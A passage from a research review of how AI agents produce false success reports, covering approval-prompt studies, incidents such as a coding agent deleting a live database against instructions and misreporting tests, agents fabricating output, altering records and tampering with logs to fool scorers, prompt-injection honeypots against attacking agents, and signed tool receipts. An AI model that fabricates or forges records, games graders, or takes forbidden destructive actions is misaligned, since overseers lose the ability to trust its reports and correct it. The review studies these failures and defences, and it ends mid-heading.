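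Participants fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first three tasks and 51% in the second half, after seeing their earlier results. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Success rates on individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, so the overall 39% depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a case very close to forged success output. A participant was ordering food through Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant read the log and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

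That was a single incident in the first of three small studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the last study, participants judged whether the agent's answers were correct, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants had the ordinary log for some questions and a new interface for others. The new interface had a checklist of the task's requirements, where a green tick meant a requirement had been met. The researchers prepared the checklist from the agent's account, so a requirement was ticked even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it.

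Participants judged 72.9% of answers correctly with the log and 77.1% with the checklist. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the small gain came from rejecting two correct answers with the log and none with the checklist. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the log and 4.8 with the checklist. Each interface had only 11 such cases, so the size of this increase is uncertain. But one would expect an increase from a display that repeats the agent's claims in a more official-looking form.

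Deliberate deception was even harder to notice. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with manipulated agents on tasks such as ranking job applicants and answering email. When the only warning was a notice at the start, 8.6% of participants later reported anything unusual, including those who were unsure, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. None of the nine scenarios used a forged record of success.

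An alert that interrupted participants' work raised the share who noticed something to 25.0%. It helped most where checking was easy. In a web search task, the share rose from 9.8% to 50%, but in a task about choosing transport it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. These comparisons need caution because Li and colleagues give two incompatible sets of group sizes, one with about 100 people per type of warning and one with 183, 60 and 60. The alert also appeared only when the agent's output was suspicious, which a real system would need some way to detect. Some participants who missed the attack took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected, and trusted it more afterwards.

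Agents give operators many false claims to catch even when no attacker is involved. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* examined 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of cases where developers had challenged such a claim and the agent had admitted the problem, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time. The study does not show how many false claims developers accepted without noticing.

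### Approval fatigue

These experiments gave people a handful of tasks and a reason to concentrate, whereas an operator at work may see hundreds of prompts in a session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that the user's review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to go ahead without a prompt. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command without its effect on the files. Some reports had both problems. Switching prompts off after the first hundred is understandable, particularly if they were of little use.

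According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both told a US government consultation that approval fatigue was a core vulnerability, because users who get used to prompts start approving actions without scrutiny. The paper also reports that Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit this by wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

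Adding more prompts can reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with each request, and finds that a guard that refers more actions to this reviewer can be less safe than one that refers fewer. The result comes from a model of fatigue, not an experiment on people, so a company can't use it to determine how many prompts a day are too many.

The Singapore Consensus describes Microsoft's approach as sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. Impact is the better criterion for forged success output. A false approval removes the agent's reason to be uncertain, so a system that escalated only when the agent expressed doubt would let the release through. Publishing software to customers has a high impact whatever the log contains, so the impact criterion would still send the release to a person.

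Having a language model approve actions instead of the user is no safer here. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, finds that this is often the only way commercial agents let users avoid prompts, and that users may have little control over the model. Like AlignmentCheck, that model may read the same forged record as the agent.

### What a useful prompt contains

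A prompt can protect the operator from a false record only if some of its content comes from outside the agent's context. The harness is in a good position to supply this. It knows exactly which action it is about to carry out, and it can query other systems itself. For the release agent, a prompt might look like this:

| Part of the prompt | Where the harness gets it | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
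| Exact action | The tool request it is about to run | Publish version 4.2 |
| Target | The settings of the publishing service | All customers |
| Evidence | Its own queries to the login and approval systems | No administrator login this evening; no approval for this version |
| Possibility of undoing it | A rule that the company wrote in advance | Customers may install it before anyone can withdraw it |

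*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. The last row follows this suggestion, which also helps the operator judge how much time the decision deserves.

The agent's explanation can stay in the approval prompt if the harness labels it as the agent's account and displays it separately from the evidence. The operator can then compare the two and has a clear reason to stop if they conflict. The prompt should also appear in a part of the screen that tool output cannot write to or imitate, following the old idea of a trusted path.

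*Truthgate* (2026) applies the same principle to coding agents. Software outside the agent reruns the original tests on the finished code and logs every change to a file. When the agent declares the work done, its report can be compared with a test result that the agent did not write.

Which evidence the operator sees matters as much as where it comes from. Before the malicious merge, a list of changed files would have been little help to the developer, because the forged change and the real one both affected a login page. The harness could have displayed the real code, but then the developer would have had to do the work they had delegated. One line from the harness's own history, showing that the agent had never fetched the code it claimed to have reviewed, would have been enough to alert the developer.

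Evidence from the harness can still be wrong, for instance if its query also reaches the test server, and the operator would then have even less reason to doubt the false login. Apparently no one has tested whether prompts of this kind help people detect forged records. Expectations should be modest, since some participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues saw the decisive evidence and misread it. "No approval for this version" should be easier to interpret than the output of a test program, but operators who have approved the last 50 releases may not read it at all.

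Approval prompts can work only as often as reviewers have time to investigate. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. At 10.8 minutes each, 50 decisions would take nine hours. Those times include writing and repairing code, so approving a release could be much quicker, but no reviewer can investigate hundreds of actions a day.

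The harness can save much of this time by not asking about what ordinary code can decide. If the approval system has no record for version 4.2, the harness can refuse to publish it without prompting the operator. The operator then handles only releases that have a genuine approval, and questions that a lookup cannot answer, such as whether the approver looked at the right code.

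## Reports from real use: false logins and false repairs

Oversight experiments use tasks researchers designed. Incident reports show what happens when an agent misleads people who rely on it for their own purposes, and in one prominent case those people were intruders.

### Stolen credentials that did not work

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. It used several copies of Claude Code to do 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and gave approval at a few points, such as before the agents used stolen credentials to move further into a network.

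During the operation, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. In a shorter summary of the campaign, Anthropic says Claude "occasionally hallucinated credentials", so it probably invented at least some of the credentials that did not work.

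Anthropic quotes none of Claude's false claims to have working passwords, so it is unclear whether Claude wrote that a system had accepted a login or only listed a password it did not have. The two claims were close in this campaign, because Claude also tested the credentials it collected and worked out which services each one opened.

It is also unclear whether the operators believed any of these claims. Anthropic says only that the operators had to validate every claimed result carefully, and it does not describe how they found the errors. In one of its examples, a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing one to four hours of the agent's work. If the operators worked this way, they had time to try a password but not to retrace how the agent got it.

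The attackers' tools tested whether an attack on a software vulnerability had worked by waiting for the target system to send back a signal, so the attackers did not have to rely on Claude's report. Anthropic describes no such check for credentials, which Claude tested itself.

Claude also kept files listing the stolen credentials and the progress of the attack. The attackers used these files to resume work after interruptions and to hand it over to others. A false credential in such a file could mislead a later session, just as a forged memory entry could. It could also lead an investigator to count an account as compromised by mistake.

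BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some security researchers and AI practitioners called the whole account "made up" or overstated. An article in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of press reports about harm from AI, quotes the independent researcher Kevin Beaumont saying the attackers "aren't inventing something new". His objection is about whether the attack was new and doesn't address the false credentials. Outsiders can't easily check those, because Anthropic's report contains no transcripts, count of false claims or technical indicators such as the addresses of the attackers' servers.

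### A database that could be restored

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent, which builds software from descriptions in ordinary language, wrongly told Jason Lemkin that a repair was impossible. Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had spent nine days building an app with the agent when, according to SaaStr, it deleted a live database despite eleven warnings in capital letters not to change anything. The database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, SaaStr says.

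The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, could not restore the data. He believed this at first. On 19 July he tried the rollback and it worked, according to posts quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). According to The Stack, Replit had already explained in its quick-start guide that a rollback reverses database changes, so he could have checked the claim there.

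This was a false report of failure, the opposite of forged success output, but it could have done as much harm, because Lemkin might have given up on data he could still recover. The agent may not have known about the feature. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, and Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin considered both ignorance and fabrication possible.

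The false reports of success came earlier. On 18 July, Lemkin complained that the agent had been covering up bugs all day with fake data and fake reports, and "lying about our unit test" (a check of one small part of a program). The posts that The Register quotes do not show how he found out, or whether the agent had reported tests that never ran or misdescribed tests that did.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The statement Fortune quotes does not mention the tests. Replit then separated development databases from live ones, which limits what a mistaken agent can destroy. It also gave the agent access to its documentation, which should make the agent less likely to deny that a rollback exists. Neither change would stop the agent from reporting a test that never ran.

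Press coverage also relied on the agent's own explanation. Tom's Hardware quotes its admission that it had "panicked" and run commands without permission. A log can confirm which commands ran, but not that the agent panicked. The model wrote that explanation afterwards, under pressure from an angry user, and it may be no more reliable than its earlier statement about the rollback. SaaStr repeats the word, in quotation marks, when explaining why the agent deleted the data.

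### Files moved to a folder that did not exist

In the same month, product manager Anuraag Gupta lost files while trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) reports that the agent hallucinated a series of file operations.

The agent gave Gupta a slightly different explanation. It said that its command to create a new folder had probably failed without an error message, and that it had then tried to move his files there and misread those commands as successful. If so, the move commands did run but the agent was wrong about what they had done, which would make this a case of silent ingestion rather than pure invention.

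Moving a file to a folder that does not exist can rename the file to the folder's name, and each later file moved there can overwrite the previous one. An ordinary move may have destroyed the data this way, though the agent said only that the files had gone to an unknown location.

The agent was misled first. It would have found the problem before moving any files if it had checked that the new folder existed. It discovered its mistake only when repeated searches failed to find the files.

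The agent then told Gupta that it had lost his data, but also that security restrictions prevented it from searching outside the project folder. So it could not have known that the files were gone for good. Replit's agent had said just as definitely that a database was gone, but Lemkin then restored it.

### Results from a script that never ran

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. In *Your Agent Lied About Running the Code*, Wu Long summarises OpenClaw bug report 60497. A user asked the agent to write a Python script to read a table and calculate basic statistics. The computer could not find Python, so the tool returned a "command not found" error. The agent replied with column names and row counts and said it had saved the script in the user's workspace, but no such file existed.

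Wu Long notes that the harness had passed the error on correctly, so the model fabricated the output. Experiments by Kaynar and colleagues suggest that such cases are in the minority. Wu Long thinks this happened because models tend to complete the familiar sequence of writing a script, running it and showing the results. That is plausible, but one case isn't enough to test it.

The missing Python program explains why the script could not run, but not why the file was missing, since saving a text file does not require Python. The agent may have tried to use Python to create the file too, or it may never have tried to save one. Wu Long does not say whether the user relied on the invented statistics.

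A user of Antigravity, Google's coding application, described a similar case on the company's developer forum in *Antigravity bug*. The agent reported "100% success" in tests of a new component called RateLimiter. The user searched every branch of the project's version history and found no such component, nor any sign that anyone had saved a version and then undone it. Only log files in the project had changed in the past hour.

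These checks don't depend on the agent's account, but they could miss a file that the agent created and then deleted without saving it to the version history. The application may also be partly at fault, since the user says its "Accept all" button reported success without writing any files. If the application failed to save files the agent had proposed, the agent had some reason to think they existed, but it would still have invented the test results.

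Smaller errors of this kind seem to annoy people regularly. In another thread on the same forum, *When I build an app, gemini constantly lies to me*, several users complain that Gemini says it has updated or deleted a file when it has not. One reports needing five or ten attempts to get a change written.

### Security incidents that never happened

Balaghi Eynalou describes a false report that is closer to the accepted login in the build log, because it concerned a security breach. In March 2026, an OpenClaw agent was testing whether software could escape from a container, which is meant to isolate programs from the rest of the machine. The agent falsely confirmed that it had written a file to the host machine with high privileges. An operator who believed this would conclude that the isolation had failed and might spend days rebuilding a sound system.

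The agent reached its models through OpenRouter, a service that can switch between models during a session. Over about 21 hours, nine models from five providers answered 143 requests without the operator's knowledge. Balaghi Eynalou first blamed a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model for the false confirmation, then used OpenRouter's activity log to trace it to one with 12 billion parameters.

Balaghi Eynalou blames the failure on the switching between models, not on any particular model. Switching did make it harder to find out which model had written the false line. But one session, with no comparison, is not enough to establish that switching caused the fabrication, because the small model might have written the same line if it had handled the whole session.

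*When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh*t Up*, by therealjhuber, describes how a user chose between several options based on a security incident that Claude had invented. The agent later searched the relevant files, found no trace of the incident and admitted making it up. The user then asked for a handoff note for a new session and specified that it must contain no hallucinations. The note still described output that a command had never returned, and a new session would have had no reason to doubt it. This is one user's account, without outside confirmation.

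### Forgery by outsiders and by agents

The false statements in the cases above came from a model, sometimes after a tool had failed. As far as these reports show, no outsider planted any of them.

The evidence for forgery by outsiders is still mostly demonstrations. *BrokenClaw Part 4* (veganmosfet, 2026) describes one from March 2026, in which an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 fetched a web page. The real status code was 200 (success), but the page's text imitated a 302, the code for content that has moved elsewhere. The agent followed the false redirect and eventually ran a program that secretly did something harmful. The forged code was not a success message, but it misled the agent in the same way, even though the genuine code was in the same tool result.

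None of these reports describes a confirmed malicious use of forged success output. The GTG-1002 attackers deceived Claude by claiming to work for legitimate security firms, not by forging a record. But public reports are far from complete, and a victim could easily classify a forged-output attack as ordinary prompt injection or mistake it for an error by the agent.

*AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (Liu and Gold, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, agents themselves tried to falsify records during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. In the most serious case, an agent used several fake identities to try to get human reviewers to accept malicious code into a public software project. When challenged, it altered earlier records. The institute had given the models internet access and relaxed their safeguards. It found no evidence of real-world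 harm.

The other case comes from a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in July. Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents tried to trick the scoring program into accepting cheats as successes, including by trying to tamper with logs.

Falsifying a log does more damage than writing a false summary. An operator who doubts a summary can check it against the log, but if the agent has also altered the log to match, the operator needs a record that the agent could not change.

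### What incident reports leave out

People can report a false success only after they discover it. In most of these cases the truth was fairly easy to establish, because a file was missing or a rollback worked. People may never notice a wrong total in a business report, or that an agent skipped a test on code that happened to work. Published incidents are also skewed towards dramatic losses, since a deleted database attracts far more attention than a false "file updated" message.

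The reports do not give rates either. Anthropic writes "frequently" and "occasionally" without saying how many credentials Claude claimed to have or how many failed. Balaghi Eynalou reports one false confirmation in 143 requests, but wrote about that session because something had gone wrong in it, so the figure is not a rate. The AI Security Institute does give a total of 10 runs with unsanctioned actions among 122 challenges, but it counted actions against real people and organisations, not altered records. Controlled experiments such as those of Kaynar and colleagues are a better guide to frequency, even though most of the models they tested are older.

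Most accounts also come from somebody with a stake in the story.

| Case | Main account | Confirmation from others |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic, which develops Claude | None known for the false credentials |
| Replit | Lemkin, the affected customer | Replit confirmed the deletion |
| Gemini CLI | Gupta, the affected user | None known; the AI Incident Database lists one press report and words the case as an allegation |
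| OpenClaw | A user's bug report, retold by Wu Long | None known |

An account can be true even if its source has a stake in it, and it can be hard to tell which way that stake would bias the source. The invented credentials make Claude look less reliable, which is some reason to believe Anthropic's account of them. But they also support a reassuring point in the same report, that fully autonomous cyberattacks still face an obstacle.

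Independent investigators may depend on the company they are investigating. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, and OpenAI could redact what they published. They state that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to take their word for that, but the report is still better evidence than a company's account of its own models.

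Users' reports can be easier to check than companies' reports, even though they carry less authority. The Antigravity user listed each search of the project's history, so anyone with access to the project could repeat the searches. The accounts of the Replit tests and the GTG-1002 credentials omit the original tool results, which would show whether the model invented a success or misread a real response.

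## Fake logins used as decoys against attacking agents

Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 leaves open whether Claude concluded that any system had accepted its useless passwords. Defenders can study this directly with a honeypot, a decoy system that accepts an intruder's login and returns fake output. The intruder wastes effort on the decoy or reveals their presence, and the defender can record every command. Honeypots for human intruders are decades old, and since 2024 researchers have tested them on language-model agents.

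### From the accepted password to the simulated files

Suppose the software company places a decoy server, or honeypot, beside its real login service. An attacking agent finds the decoy by scanning the network and tries a common password. The decoy accepts it and prints an ordinary success line. When the agent lists files and opens one, the decoy returns invented names and contents, perhaps including a password for another decoy. POTEMKIN had to intercept an agent's tool responses to create a false environment, but a honeypot's owner already controls the server that sends them.

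The success line is genuine because the decoy accepted the password, but the agent mistakes the decoy for a real system. As with the test server that accepts everybody, neither a receipt nor a read-back check of the same server would expose the mistake.

Simple decoys such as Cowrie, an open-source honeypot for remote logins over SSH, have a fixed set of files and scripted replies. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoy in which a small language model invents each file only when the intruding agent asks for it. Ordinary software then checks the file against everything the decoy has already shown and stores it, so a database account named in one file still exists when the agent looks for it later. This consistency matters because agents check what they find. When this software was removed from a version that used a larger OpenAI model to write the files, the attacker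 broke into four of 15 real applications, up from one.

### Decoys that plant instructions

The first decoys built for AI agents relied on prompt injection. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a modified Cowrie server that Palisade Research left open to the internet for about three months. Its login banner, command output and some files contained instructions addressed to a language model. An ordinary bot would not follow these instructions. The researchers' own GPT-4o agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, and a person would usually take longer.

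Out of 8,130,731 attempts, the server identified eight possible AI agents, about one in a million. One of the eight was probably a person, since the intruder often took more than 10 seconds between commands. But an agent that ignored the planted instructions would have looked like an ordinary bot. The study therefore measures how many intruders followed those instructions, not how many believed the login.

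*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents Mantis, a system that uses the accepted login more directly. One of its decoys is a file server that lets anyone in. Immediately after the success line, the server sends an instruction, hidden from people by formatting characters. Waiting until the intruder has logged in helps confirm hostile intent, and the researchers also found that agents were easier to steer after making some progress.

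In one version, the instruction sends the agent into an endless file system, where every folder contains more folders with names that suggest passwords or backups. Once inside, none of the agents tried to turn back. Another version gets the agent to run a program that gives the defender control of the attacker's computer, which raises legal and ethical problems.

Pasquini and colleagues tested three attack agents on three easy practice machines, with 10 runs for each combination of settings. Without Mantis, the agents succeeded in 6 to 10 of each 10 runs. With it, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, and Mantis trapped or counterattacked them about 95% of the time. The main tests used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. No test used the false login without the planted instruction, so the results don't show how much the login contributed. Mantis might work less well now, since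 GPT-5.2 almost never followed planted instructions in tests by Choi and colleagues.

### Decoys that plant only false information

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) proposes 15 techniques, only one of which requires prompt injection. Another uses almost the same false record as the build log. The defender plants a false log entry of an administrator logging in from a particular address. The agent tries to connect to that address, where it finds a similar entry pointing to the next one. The defender can also plant a false entry of an update that fixed all known vulnerabilities, which leads the agent to stop looking for them. These entries are forged success output in the strict sense because the logins and fixes never happened.

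Decoys can also cause agents to fabricate information. In one test, three files formed a loop, each listing the next as the location of a password. GPT-4o recognised the loop but kept going back to "double check" the files. It invented hidden files after three rounds and hidden credentials after eight.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues report protecting all 11 practice machines they tested, but they counted planted misinformation as successful once it entered the agent's own notes, whether or not the agent abandoned its attack. They expected the techniques to keep working on future models because the weaknesses being exploited come from how language models are designed and trained.

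Fixed decoys have done less well in later tests. Wang, Zhao and colleagues deployed 13 decoys at once, based on this work and on Mantis, against four newer models. Each model attacked 15 web applications with known vulnerabilities, three times each. The attackers succeeded in 29 of the 60 pairings of model and application, the same number as with no defence. They ignored decoys that did not fit what they were trying, and dropped others, including SSH accounts, after one or two checks. Stronger models may be only part of the explanation, because the targets also differed from those in the earlier studies.

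### False reports of a successful break-in

The growing decoy did much better against the same four models. Headers, page comments and similar places advertised an SSH maintenance login, while the real application remained open to attack. Wang, Zhao and colleagues then traced the evidence behind each agent's claim that it had completed its task.

| Attacking model | Applications broken into without a defence | With AgentSnare | Completion reports based on decoy evidence, Cowrie | Same, AgentSnare |
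|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13.2% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 49.4% | 96.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 24.8% | 81.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 21.4% | 86.0% |

Across all four models, 648 of 724 completion reports relied on evidence from AgentSnare's decoy. This is probably the most direct measurement so far of whether agents believe a break-in succeeded when it gained them nothing. It is imperfect because agents submitted about four reports per run on average, and some may have been guesses.

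After first entering Cowrie, agents directed only 20% of their later actions to it, compared with 57% for AgentSnare. Both decoys used the same advertised login, so the difference comes from what agents found after getting in. An accepted login does not seem to hold these agents for long unless the system behind it keeps responding consistently. By the same reasoning, a forged login line in a build log might be less convincing to an agent that could explore the supposed session, which the release agent cannot do.

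Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, tested a different design on 40 vulnerable web applications. Claude Opus 4.8 read each application's code and planned bait such as fake pages and credentials. Once a visitor took the bait or attacked a predicted weak point, an isolated copy of the application handled all their later requests. When Opus 4.8 was also the attacker, the number of real applications compromised fell from 26 to five. With ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026, the number fell from 20 to zero, though nine of the 40 applications had no valid run with the decoy.

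For 14 applications, ARTEX's exploit still worked, but on the copy instead of the real system. Roh and colleagues did not test blocking the same visitors, so their results don't show that deceiving attackers protects better than blocking them.

ARTEX reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs with decoys, and in 20 of those 30 it had no working exploit. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. This seems to conflict with the high rate for Opus 4.6 in the table, but Roh and colleagues had told their attackers to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts and had asked Opus 4.8 to note any decoys. They did not record whether Opus 4.8's exploits worked on the copy, so it may have avoided the fake secrets and still mistaken the copy for the real application.

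### Agents that recognise decoys

The most common objection is that capable agents will recognise decoys, and *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) provides some support for it. The decoy was a fake endpoint (a web application address that accepts requests) designed to get the attacking agent to hand over its own API key (the password for its model service). The attackers reached the real target in 46 of 48 runs without the decoy and in 38 of 48 with it. Two of the eight agents tested accounted for six of the eight prevented attacks. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 recognised the request as an attempt to steal credentials and refused it. But a request for the agent's own key is unusually suspicious, so this does not show that the same models would doubt an ordinary accepted login.

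Attackers can also warn their agents about decoys. *Rouxii* (2026) describes an attack agent that knows the typical signs of honeypots. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues ran it on GPT-5.4 against AgentSnare, 77.6% of its completion reports were based on decoy evidence, compared with 96.5% for the unwarned agent. They conclude that the warned agent was more cautious about submitting proof, but it submitted 236 reports based on decoy evidence and the unwarned agent submitted 166, which suggests otherwise. Rouxii is also a different agent and may simply submit more reports. It did not break into any real application, but GPT-5.4 had broken into only three without a defence, so this is a weak test of whether a warned agent can escape the decoys.

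Recognising one decoy doesn't necessarily protect an agent from the next. ARTEX described an item as a decoy or trap in 10 runs, and in five of those it still reported another planted secret as genuine. In one case it decided that a leaked password was a decoy because the login failed, then reported a secret key from the same file. It could test the password by trying to log in, but it had no equally simple test for the key.

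*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a whitepaper from the security company Horizon3.ai, compares 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human security testers. It concludes that deception still works on AI, though for different reasons. According to Roh and colleagues, the underlying study found that models often act on traps they say they have recognised. That study used questionnaires, so ARTEX's behaviour is useful evidence that something similar happens in real attacks.

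*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that an adaptive agent can use signs of deception to decide whether a machine is worth further effort. Even if the agent abandons decoys, the defender might still benefit, because the agent could also abandon a real system that looks like a decoy.

### Honest agents that enter a decoy

A legitimate agent could also find a decoy and mistake it for the real thing. Designers try to prevent this by placing decoys outside normal workflows, or by showing them only after a visitor exploits something. In the tests by Roh and colleagues, an ordinary web crawler visited after each of 117 recorded runs with decoys, and the router never sent it to the copy. But the crawler only followed links, whereas a customer's agent might also log in, search or upload files.

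Roh and colleagues' router never sends a visitor back to the real application. If it misclassified the release agent, the agent might publish version 4.2 to a copy that no customer uses and report success. Roh and colleagues recommend that operators keep a way to release a misclassified visitor. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a more limited response, in which the system acts only against the client that used a fake credential, and measures the effect on a legitimate client of the same system.

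Planted false records are harder to contain because they can also mislead the company's own agents. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues require that decoys not confuse legitimate users, and they suggest hiding text in places such as page comments and unused configuration fields. People rarely read these, but the company's agents may. A maintenance agent could skip a necessary repair if it reads a false record that all vulnerabilities are fixed. The company could give its agents a list of the decoys, but an intruder who obtained the list could avoid them all.

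### Whether more sceptical agents would weaken decoys

Training models to doubt their tools would protect honest users from forged records, but it would also make decoys less effective against attackers who use the same models. Resistance to planted instructions already protects ordinary users from prompt injection, but it also undermines Mantis, which depends on injecting prompts into attacking agents.

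The conflict is smaller for protections that don't rely on the model's suspicion, such as a read-back check over a separate connection. An intruder usually has no such connection and learns about the target mainly from what the target returns. Better access to independent records would therefore help the company's agents much more than the intruder's.

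## Tests of defences that authenticate the record

A company's own harness is one source of independent records, because it runs the tool calls itself. Some researchers have tried to make its records of those calls impossible for a model or an outsider to forge. Others leave the records unsigned and try to stop models from mistaking forged data for real data.

### How a receipt works

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a design called NabaOS. Suppose the build agent's model asks to log in as an administrator. The harness runs the login tool, then computes a hash of the tool's input and another of its output. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and any change to the text produces a different one. The harness joins these two hashes to an ID number, the tool's name and the time. From the combined string and a secret key $K$, it computes a code by a standard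 method called HMAC:

$$\text{code} = \mathrm{HMAC}_K(\text{ID} \mid \text{tool name} \mid \text{input hash} \mid \text{output hash} \mid \text{time}).$$

The harness stores these details and the code as a receipt. It gives the model the tool's output and the receipt's ID, but never the key. Without the key, neither the model nor a stranger who posts a comment can feasibly compute a valid code for a call that never ran.

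Separate software, the verifier, then checks the model's answer. The model has to label each claim as tool output, an inference, a statement from an outside source and so on, and cite a receipt for it. For a claim about tool output, the verifier looks up the receipt and recomputes the code. It then compares the claim with the number of results listed in the receipt and with a few facts, also in the receipt, that the harness extracted from the output, such as a sender's name. Models supplied the labels in about 85–92% of responses, and the verifier treats responses without them as unsupported.

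The formula as printed leaves out the result count and the extracted facts, although Basu writes that a change to the count would invalidate the code. Anyone who could edit the stored receipts could change a login's extracted result from "refused" to "accepted", and the code would still match. The model can't do this, because the harness keeps the receipts. A verifier could also extract the facts again from the raw output, which the output hash protects. It would be simpler to include both fields in the string.

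### A benchmark of planted errors

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 synthetic scenarios in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Each combines a user's request, simulated tool output and a written response. The response is accurate in 600 scenarios. The other 1,200 contain planted errors of six types, with 200 scenarios for each type.

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Reference to a tool call that never ran | 94.2% |
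| Claim that a tool found nothing when it found something | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact from the tool's output | 89.1% |
| Wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| Web source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Overall, NabaOS detected 91% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the accurate responses. The best alternative, a small classifier that judged responses by features of their text, detected 68% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the accurate responses.

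These figures should be treated as approximate. Since the six types are equally common, their rates should average to the overall rate, but they average 87%. None of the six percentages corresponds to a whole number of scenarios out of 200 either. Basu also doesn't explain why 5.8% of the fabricated tool references escaped a check that only has to look for a missing receipt.

A more serious limitation is how Basu constructed the errors. Each fabricated tool reference contains an ID that doesn't exist, so the verifier can catch it by looking up the ID. A real agent may give no ID and merely write "I logged in as administrator", in which case the verifier first has to recognise that the sentence needs a receipt.

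Maxwell (2026) tested that step in *Epistemic Guard*. A separate program sits between the agent and its tools and signs a receipt for each call, so the signing key stays outside the agent's process. The receipt shows whether the call succeeded, ran and failed, or was rejected by the tool before running. When the agent replies, a small language model looks for claims of completed actions in the reply, and ordinary code searches for a matching receipt from a successful call.

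The cryptography worked as intended; for example, the software rejected all 200 receipts that Maxwell had altered. The software had more difficulty interpreting the agent's replies. In 60 live runs, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 acceptable replies (38%). Seven of those false alarms came from sentences in which the agent honestly reported a failed attempt.

The receipts still helped. Without them, the same system flagged 24 of the 34 acceptable replies, and the published accuracy implies that it caught the same number of false ones. A general-purpose 12-billion-parameter model did about as well as Maxwell's system when given the same list of verified calls. Its published accuracy implies that it caught all 26 unsupported claims with 12 false alarms. The trusted list may therefore matter more than how it is compared with the reply, though 60 runs are too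 few to be sure.

### Receipts in ZeroClaw

ZeroClaw Labs' *Tool Receipts* describes a version of Basu's idea in ZeroClaw, agent software that runs continuously and can serve several conversations at once. The HMAC covers the tool's name, its arguments, its full result and the time. ZeroClaw creates a new key each time it starts and keeps the key only in memory.

ZeroClaw attaches the receipt to the text of the tool result, where the model can read it, and instructs the model to repeat receipts in its replies. The software can also print its own list of receipts below a reply, so a user may see two lists, one of them written by the model. An invented receipt in the model's list would itself be forged success output, and it would look as convincing as a real one because only the running software has the key to check it.

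ZeroClaw's list of receipts also leaves out work done by background agents. When an agent hands a task to another agent without waiting for it, the software prints the list before the second agent has finished. If the build agent delegated its tests this way, the user would see no receipt for them whether or not they ran. Receipts from agents that the main agent waits for do appear.

ZeroClaw also discards the key when it restarts, so nobody, including auditors, can verify earlier receipts. ZeroClaw Labs plans a permanent database of receipts, but does not plan to make them verifiable across restarts.

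### Four ways to get a false login into the log

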